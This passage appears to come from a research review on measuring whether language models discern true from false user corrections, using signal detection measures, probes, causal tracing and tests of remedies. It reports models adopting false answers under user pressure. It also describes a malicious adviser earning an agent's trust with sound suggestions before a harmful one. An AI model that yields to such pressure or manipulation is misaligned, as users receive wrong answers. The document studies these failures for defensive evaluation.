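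Comparing a model's performance with and without advice works for actions as well as answers. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, malicious advice lowered success about twice as much as helpful advice raised it, but success was already high without advice, so it had less room to rise than to fall. Helpful advice achieved 69% of the possible gain, and malicious advice caused 57% of the possible loss. The same caution applies to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which concludes that unanimous wrong peers increase harmful changes of answer much more than unanimous correct peers increase beneficial ones. It measures both increases from a baseline with mixed peers, and a model that already corrects most of its errors there has little room to improve.

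A tester should therefore report H and F along with d′ and c, and include a condition that asks the model to reconsider but doesn't suggest an answer. A swap test can show whether the model is responding to the source's record or to something else, provided a separate question checks whether the model understood the record. When the prompt states the source's reliability, the tester can also use Bayes' theorem to calculate how strongly the model should respond to the testimony.

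Publishing H and F also lets developers work out how a model would perform in their own setting. If users with citations were right in 10% of disagreements, Basta and colleagues' rates imply that GPT-6 Luna Pro would end up with the right answer 84% of the time and Ministral 3 8B 26%. If those users were right in 90% of disagreements, the figures would be 71% and 83%, so the model with much worse discrimination would do better. GPT-6 Luna Pro could nearly close that gap by lowering its threshold. With the H and F it showed when users repeated themselves, it would be right 82% of the time.

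## Why a flaw the model can detect may not change its answer

A low d′ doesn't show why a model fails to tell true corrections from false ones. Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge it needs, but in several experiments models failed even though they had that knowledge. All six of Pradhan and Goley's main models could find the impossible confidence interval, for example, but in the chat they gave the analyst no less weight than if the message had contained no statistics.

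There are three likely explanations. The model may never check for the flaw. People can work out 17 × 24 but don't do so whenever they see the two numbers, and a model may compare an interval with a sample size only when somebody asks it to. Or the model may find the flaw but give other evidence more weight. Or something else, such as the description of a method, may settle the answer whatever the check finds.

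It is hard to tell these explanations apart from a model's answers alone. Zhang and colleagues asked about the observers' records and the binder's location separately, so a right answer about the records doesn't show that the model compared them when it chose a location. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured summary of the case raised the swap effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These models could use the records when told how to weigh evidence, but the result doesn't show why they hadn't done so without that instruction.

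A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it checked the testimony. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned an interval but still relied on the analyst, it had made the check without changing its answer. Most of the models' reasoning contained no such doubt, but the written reasoning may have been incomplete, so researchers have looked for evidence of the check inside the model.

### Reading a model's internal state

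A language model processes text in layers. Each word has a long list of numbers, which every layer updates using the lists of earlier words. (Models actually use tokens, which can be parts of words.) The final layer's list for the last word determines which word comes next.

A linear probe tests whether these lists contain a particular piece of information. Pradhan and Goley took the list at the end of the prompt from threads with valid statistics and from threads with impossible ones. They averaged the lists in each group and subtracted the "impossible" average from the "valid" one, which gives a direction from "impossible" to "valid". A new thread's score is its position along that direction. They built a second probe the same way to separate suitable methods from misplaced jargon.

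They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed just by picking up phrases from the retention thread. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random valid example scores higher than a random impossible one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe always gets the order backwards. The table gives averages over the six pairs of training and test fields, at layer 8 of 64.

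| What the probe separates | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable method or misplaced jargon, in the thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The same, after the model has finished reasoning | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid or impossible statistics, message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid or impossible statistics, in the thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The signal for method is fairly convincing. Messages with misplaced jargon were shorter, but OLMo's average was still 0.79 with the effect of length removed. With the effect of the amount of jargon removed, the averages were 0.93 for Qwen and 0.89 for OLMo. The probe may still be detecting whether a method fits the question rather than whether it is sound.

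Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models detect whether a statistic is valid when they see the message alone, and that the presence of other sources suppresses this signal. But the two figures for the message alone come from a more generous measure, which also counts a probe as successful if it consistently gets the ranking backwards. A probe trained on the disease messages and tested on the retention messages ranked every impossible statistic above every valid one, and it scored a perfect 1.00. With the ordinary AUC, the averages would be about 0.40 and 0.46, so the models had no common signal for invalid statistics even without other sources.

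Results from the advertising field also suggest that the probe detected something other than validity. OLMo and Qwen almost never identified the impossible p-value when asked to review the message. Yet a probe trained on the retention messages separated valid from impossible advertising messages with an AUC of 1.00 in OLMo and 0.78 in Qwen. The impossible versions in both fields contained a p-value with a long string of zeros, which may be what the probe detected. If so, the probe's drop to near chance in the thread doesn't show that the models detected the flaw and then lost that information.

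### What a failed probe can't prove

A probe can fail even when the information is present, because it tests for one kind of pattern in one place. Pradhan and Goley probed the end of the prompt, but a model might represent the flaw only at the interval itself. The model might also use a different pattern in each field, since the near-chance figures only show that no single direction worked across fields. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested within the retention field separated valid from impossible intervals in the thread with an AUC of 0.995. That probe may also have relied on the zeros, but it shows that the two messages could still be told apart.

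The information might also follow a nonlinear pattern, which a linear probe can't capture. Pradhan and Goley tried a small neural network as a probe, and it did no better on validity, scoring 0.53 to 0.55. But it was worse than the linear probe at separating methods, scoring 0.67 in Qwen and 0.84 in OLMo, so it was not a strictly more sensitive test.

An AUC near 0.5 across all threads can also result from a check that runs only occasionally. Suppose a model noticed the impossible number in 15% of threads, and its internal state perfectly distinguished those threads from ones with valid statistics but did not distinguish the rest. The AUC would be 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.58. OLMo's 0.56 is therefore compatible with a check that runs in a minority of threads, as the written reasoning suggests.

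A model can contain information that it doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Tracing the analyst's message through the layers

Causal tracing does this in three runs. In the first, the model reads the thread normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the words in which the analyst presents the estimate, which shifts the model's answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original numbers for some of the words at a single layer. They then calculate how much of the original answer returns:

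recovery = (restored answer − noisy answer) / (original answer − noisy answer)

A recovery of 0 means restoring those numbers made no difference, and 1 means it brought back the whole answer. Repeating this for each layer shows where the information is at each stage.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's words worked in the lower layers, but in the upper layers it worked only at the point where the answer begins, with the change occurring between layers 46 and 52. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, and Pradhan and Goley take this as evidence that the model processes both in the same way. But the two messages differ by only a few characters, so the curves were likely to be similar even if it didn't. The curves also show only where information travels, so they can't establish whether it raises or lowers the model's trust.

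The analyst's presentation mattered much less when other sources agreed with the analyst. Without that agreement, its effect was 7.7 times as large in Qwen and 3.4 times as large in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley interpret this as agreement switching off the method's influence. Part of the difference must have a simpler explanation, because if other people in the thread have given a similar number, the answer will be near it however the analyst presents it.

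Pradhan and Goley also measured how much each of Qwen's components directly favoured the analyst's number over the number the other sources supported. Together, the components favoured the analyst's number when the analyst's method was suitable, and favoured it less when the method was misplaced jargon. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that the result of a check, if there was one, didn't affect the answer. But they note that their measurement counts only direct contributions, so it would miss a component that works through others.

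These results best fit a model that responds to the method and either never checks the statistics or doesn't use what the check finds. They apply only to answers Qwen gives without reasoning, because the researchers made it state a number immediately. They also can't explain the Claude models' behaviour, since outsiders can't inspect those models' internals.

### How memory and context compete

Pradhan and Goley invented their companies and campaigns, so a model could not recall a competing answer. Earlier work, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), examined what happens inside a model that can. It tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 rated the false word more likely than the correct one 96% of the time, although it had completed every sentence correctly without the false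 statement.

Much of the competition took place in attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Several heads copied the false word. Two others accounted for about 70% of the opposition to it, by lowering its score rather than raising the true word's score. Turning off both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five instead raised the share of true answers to 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B raised its share from 30% to 50%.

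An attention head that suppresses copied words could make a model resist false claims without comparing them with anything the model knows, but it would then suppress true corrections too. Strengthening such a head would raise c, the model's bias against adopting corrections, without improving d′, its ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. Ortu and colleagues used only false statements, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

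Later work casts doubt on whether particular heads have such fixed roles in other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured context swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

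Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They converted the internal state at each layer into scores for the two cities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the scores clearly separated only in the second half of the network. Ortu and colleagues had also found competition between the two kinds of answer, stated and remembered, in GPT-2's later layers, so this result has held up better than findings about the roles of individual attention heads.

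### A switch between text and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where a model chooses between a passage's answer and its own. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on false passages followed by an instruction either to use only the passage or to ignore it. They then swapped internal states between prompts that differed only in this instruction and found that layers 12 to 16 encoded which source to use. The answer appeared in later layers.

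They then found a single direction in layer 16 that controlled which source the model used. With the instruction removed, setting the model's position along this direction to 6 made it answer from the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. The model got both answers right for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. The same direction worked for 73% of the questions in the ordinary chat version of Llama, without the extra training. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

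This shows how something other than a detected flaw could determine the answer. If the task sets the switch to "use the text", the model will give the text's answer even when it could have given its own. But in these experiments either an instruction or the researchers set the switch, so we don't know whether a doubtful source would change it. A tester could attribute the same claim to *Britannica* and then to fan fiction, and measure the model's position along the direction each time. If the position barely changed, the model's judgement of the source wasn't affecting the switch.

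### Whether training rewards the look of evidence

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, and people can be impressed by the wrong things. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts (Eriksson, 2012) and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008). Training on people's choices might therefore teach a model to value the look of rigour.

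They tested versions of OLMo 3 from four stages of training. Versions from the first stage had learned from example replies, and those from the second had learned from preferences. Those from the last two had also learned from problems whose answers a computer can check. The table uses the Source Preference Index to show how much more the analyst influenced the model with a suitable method and valid statistics than with each alternative.

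| Training stage | Compared with a bare claim | Compared with misplaced jargon | Compared with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preferences | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Checkable problems, version 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Checkable problems, version 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Preference training didn't create the problem in OLMo, because the model already barely reacted to impossible statistics before that stage. Preference training also reduced the effect of describing a method, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Training on checkable problems then increased that effect and the model's ability to reject misplaced jargon. It may also have helped slightly with impossible statistics, though the gap was only 0.06. Checkable problems usually reward reasoning from the numbers given rather than questioning them.

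The blindness may therefore come from the example replies or from the original training on ordinary text. Pradhan and Goley suggest that in published writing, a description of a method is a good sign of quality. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training on them would do little to teach a model to check them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test OLMo before it was trained on example replies, and results from one family of models can't establish what preference training does in others.

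Training a model to be faithful to its context would probably make it more likely to adopt any claim in the text, including a badly supported one. The altered passages that Longpre and colleagues added to T5's training looked much like the true ones, so the model got no extra reward for relying on passages that looked sound.

Comparisons of models before and after full post-training show no general shift towards relying on the text. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the share of answers from memory fell by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral 3, but rose by 20.9 in the Instruct versions. Post-training combines many kinds of data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of training for faithfulness. They may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Asking Qwen3-14B to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" instead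 of answering a question changed its share of answers from memory by 95 points.

To test whether faithfulness training causes a model to adopt false claims, a developer could train two copies of the model on the same questions and passages, changing only the reward. One copy would be rewarded for repeating the passage's answer, and the other for giving the true answer whether or not the passage was right. If faithfulness training is the cause, the first copy should adopt more false claims than the second. Including a detailed method in half of the false passages would show whether the first copy had also learned to favour claims that merely look well supported.

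## Judging whether a remedy improves discernment

A remedy clearly improves discernment if it lowers the share of false corrections the model adopts (F) without lowering the share of true ones (H).

Many remedies lower both, so we need to know how far H would have fallen if the model had simply become more reluctant. The signal detection formulas give this figure:

expected H = Φ(d′ before + z(F after))

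A model with an H of 80% and an F of 20% has a d′ of 1.68. If a new prompt cut F to 5% only by making the model more reluctant to accept corrections, H would fall to about 52%. If H instead falls only to 70%, the model has become better at telling true corrections from false ones, even though it now rejects more of both.

### Telling a model to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues wrote a prompt for this purpose and called it evidence-gated revision. It instructs the model to treat insistence, repetition and claims of expertise as reasons to recheck an answer, not to change it. The model should rework the problem if the user offers a specific argument or fact, and ask for a reason if the user gives none.

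They replayed the same conversations with three models under this prompt (the gate), a plain prompt, and a one-sentence warning not to simply agree with the user.

| Model | Prompt | F, authority | H, authority | d′, authority | F, citation | H, citation | d′, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 97.3% | 98.6% | – | 96.0% | 98.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.33 |
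| Llama 3.3 70B | Gate | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 70.0% | 96.5% | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Plain | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Warning | 4.0% | 48.6% | 1.68 | 10.7% | 65.7% | 1.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Gate | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 4.0% | 49.7% | 1.71 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Plain | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | 74.0% | 85.9% | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Warning | 65.3% | 84.6% | 0.62 | 79.3% | 83.7% | 0.16 |
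| Ministral 3 3B | Gate | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.33 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 0.08 |

When users claimed authority, the gate cut Llama's adoption of false answers from 97% to 11%, but it also cut adoption of true ones from 99% to 38%. Llama adopted nearly everything under the plain prompt, so its d′ there is too unreliable to use as a baseline. The one-sentence warning gives a better baseline, a d′ of 0.98, from which the formula predicts an H of 40% at the gate's F of 11%, slightly above the actual 38%. Compared with the warning, then, the gate made Llama more reluctant to adopt answers but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

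The result for GPT-6 Luna is similar. If it had only become more reluctant, it would have adopted about 28% of true corrections from users who claimed authority, and it adopted 32%. When users only disagreed, its d′ fell from 1.64 to 1.27. Ministral 3 3B became more willing to adopt false answers from supposed experts, though its overall result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

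Llama did better with citations, adopting fewer false answers under the gate than under the warning and slightly more true ones. The formula predicts an H of 80%, but the actual H was 96.5%. Llama's improvement was the only significant gain in d′ over both other prompts, and only barely so after correction (p = 0.045). Since only the false corrections cited invented textbooks, the gate may have led Llama to notice unfamiliar titles.

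The experiment also put the gate at a disadvantage, because the simulated users never gave an argument and never replied when the model followed the prompt and asked for a reason. Real users with a true correction could often explain it, so H might be higher in practice. But users with a false claim could invent an explanation, so F might rise too.

Even a remedy that only makes a model more reluctant can be worth having if most corrections are false. When both kinds of error cost the same, it improves results as long as the share of true corrections is below

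fall in F / (fall in F + fall in H)

With the figures for authority, this limit is 59% for Llama and 17% for GPT-6 Luna. If half of such users were right, the gate, with the same prompt for both models, would raise Llama's share of right answers from 51% to 64% and lower GPT-6 Luna's from 77% to 66%.

Asking a model to reason or reflect first had the same drawback in experiments by Qu, Fu and Hu, which Basta and colleagues cite.

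### Telling a model what to look for

A more specific instruction might help a model use a check it can already perform. Pradhan and Goley tried adding three different instructions to the prompt in their workplace chat threads where only the analyst disagreed. An instruction to think critically about all the sources had little effect. Another was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The most detailed was a checklist covering whether the precision fits the sample size, whether a correlation exceeds what the measurements allow, and whether the method suits the study.

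The table shows the analyst's influence, on their index from 0 to 1, without any addition and with the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, before | Valid statistics, checklist | Gap before | Gap with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
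| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective discernment, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their criterion misses a model that loses some trust in both but much more in the impossible ones, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. Its index fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones, so the gap between them grew from almost nothing to 0.22. The gap grew in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18.

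The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes, so some of the smaller ones could be noise. The reasons the gap widened also differed across models. The analyst influenced Qwen and OLMo more when they had the checklist, even when the statistics were impossible. The checklist may have drawn their attention to the only source that offered statistics.

The checklist names the kinds of flaw that the researchers planted, and they present it as an upper limit on what prompting could achieve, not as a practical defence. But Opus did nearly as well with the general instruction to verify the statistics, which a developer could use without knowing the flaw in advance. Its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones, which is close to what a remedy should do. The instruction worked less well for the other models, and for Sonnet the gap between the two kinds of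 statistics narrowed slightly.

These averages also cover all three fields, including the advertising thread, where the models rarely recognised the flaw even in isolation, and a reminder to check can't supply knowledge they lack. Reporting the retention thread separately would better test whether a prompt makes models use what they know. A tester should also include the message that describes the method without statistics, to see whether the prompt makes models trust the analyst less when the statistics are impossible.

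Wu and colleagues tried a reminder about motives with sponsored videos, and it raised the correlation with the rational model to 0.312 at most. Even a large rise would have been hard to interpret, because the rational model bases its predictions on intentions and incentives, the same two things the reminder mentions. Testing for discernment would require products of known quality, some good and some bad, with the same sponsorship deal.

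### Restating the evidence and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues changed how the prompt presented the evidence in their fictional cases without adding new observations. They ran all 500 cases on three Qwen models, using the original prompt and four variants. The variants added irrelevant material, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts organised as a record, or that record plus a general principle for weighing evidence.

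The table shows, in percentage points, how much the two larger models' choices depended on the sources' track records (the swap effect) and on the order of the paragraphs.

| Added to the prompt | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect, Qwen3.6-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
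| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts as a record | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Record and principle | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The fall in the order effect is a real improvement, but adding irrelevant material alone produced more than half of it. Without that control, one would have attributed the whole improvement to the restated facts. The remedy also did not work on Qwen3.5-9B, whose order effect rose with every addition and whose swap effect never exceeded 0.6 points.

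The swap effect is harder to judge because the cases have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the decisions were better. The principle accounted for most of the rise in both models, while organising the facts as a record made no reliable difference compared with prose. A model told how to weigh evidence may follow the instruction without understanding why one source deserves more trust.

Following a good rule is often enough, as it was for the support agents that changed an account only after verification, but it causes problems when the rule doesn't fit the case. With the principle, all three models still gave the right answer every time a trusted check settled the matter, so the principle didn't make them ignore decisive evidence. This was an easy test, though, because they had also been right every time without the principle.

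Varying how much the sources' records differ would be more informative. Under the formula for short records, a source that was right 7 times out of 8 has a likelihood ratio of 4 on a two-way question, and one that was right 5 times out of 8 has a ratio of 1.5. If the other evidence favours the opposite answer by 2 to 1, the listener should follow the first source and reject the second. A model that simply prefers the source with the better record would follow both when the competing source had been right only half the time.

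### Moving the calculation outside the model

A developer can also leave the decision to ordinary code. In Balakavi's system for sales calls, a model extracts the facts from the transcript, and a program compares them with the company's rules. This system caught 28 of the 31 deals in which the representative's assurance was false, while a model that made the judgement itself caught 2. When Balakavi gave the model the company's records as text, it flagged too many deals.

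Most of the improvement from 2 to 28 may come from having the price list and installation policy, without which nobody could have identified the bad deals. Comparing the code with the records given as text is fairer, because both methods have the same information. A model that flagged all 100 deals would catch all 31 bad ones, so the code's advantage also depends on how many good deals it lets through.

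The program doesn't judge the representative's honesty, because it never uses the assurance. It is therefore a good remedy wherever a reliable record exists, but it doesn't help when testimony is the only evidence. The model must still extract the right facts, and if it copies a wrong quantity from the representative, the program will calculate the wrong price. Basta and colleagues likewise expect better discrimination to require more than prompting, such as tools that let an agent verify users' claims.

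Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness combines an agent's own ratings of an adviser's suggestions in a Bayesian calculation, to make better use of the information in those ratings.

Combining its ratings of several suggestions could help an agent tell a helpful adviser from a malicious one. Suppose the agent approves of 75% of a helpful adviser's suggestions and 25% of a malicious one's. Each approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three independent approvals turn even odds into 27 to 1 that the adviser is helpful. An adviser who understood this could offer three sound suggestions and then a harmful one, so the agent should still check each new suggestion.

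A harness of this kind also has to pass tests with both malicious and helpful advisers. Blocking all advice would raise the agents' success with a malicious adviser from about 31% to 71%, which would look impressive if that were the only case tested. But it would also lower their success with a helpful adviser from about 91% to 71%. A discerning harness would keep success near 71% with a malicious adviser and near 91% with a helpful one.

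### Training on both kinds of correction

Training can change habits that instructions do not, but what the model learns depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a developer rewards right answers in conversations where 90% of the corrections are false. A model with a d′ of 1.68 could earn the most reward by raising its threshold to about 1.3. At that threshold, it would accept 2% of false corrections and 32% of true ones. It would score well on similar conversations but be no better at telling true corrections from false ones.

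Longpre and colleagues' altered passages had the opposite effect on T5, making it more inclined to accept whatever was in the text. Zhou and colleagues' training never gave models a reason to reject both peers.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2025) was an early attempt to train models both to resist persuasion and to accept it, each when appropriate. Basta and colleagues note that studies of this kind report the two rates separately, so a reader would have to combine them into d′ to see whether the training improved discernment.

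Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to resist the effect of repetition, and that training also needs a two-sided test. The trained model should still prefer better sources and respond to real corroboration. If it learned to disregard every repeat of a claim, it would ignore independent witnesses as well as copies. A tester could compare its response to a duplicated table with its response to two people who had each checked the original document.

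Pradhan and Goley suggest addressing impossible statistics by training on problems whose premises are sometimes invalid, so the model has to check them before using them. Valid premises would have to be common enough that a model couldn't earn its reward by objecting to everything, as all six models did when the researchers asked them to review a message.

### A before-and-after test

A developer who wants to know whether a remedy works could test it as follows.

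1. Choose questions that the model consistently gets wrong, and have a user argue for the right answer in one conversation and for a different wrong answer in another. Add questions that it gets right. Use none of the examples that helped in designing the remedy.
2. Give true and false corrections equally good support. Both should sometimes come with a real reference or a detailed argument, and the user should answer if the model asks for a reason.
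3. For a prompt, run the same conversations with the original prompt, the remedy, a one-sentence warning, and irrelevant text as long as the remedy. For training, compare against a copy trained on the same conversations with the true and false labels shuffled.
4. Report F, H, d′ and c for each version, and compare H with the value that reluctance alone would produce. If the original model adopts nearly everything or nearly nothing, use the warning as the starting point instead.
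5. Use enough questions. With 150 true and 150 false corrections, and rates of 80% and 20%, the 95% interval for d′ extends about 0.32 either way. For the difference between two versions tested on separate questions it extends about 0.46, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. Four times as many questions would halve these margins, and using the same questions for both versions should also narrow the second.
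6. Estimate how often corrections are true where the model will work, and calculate its share of right answers with and without the remedy at that rate.
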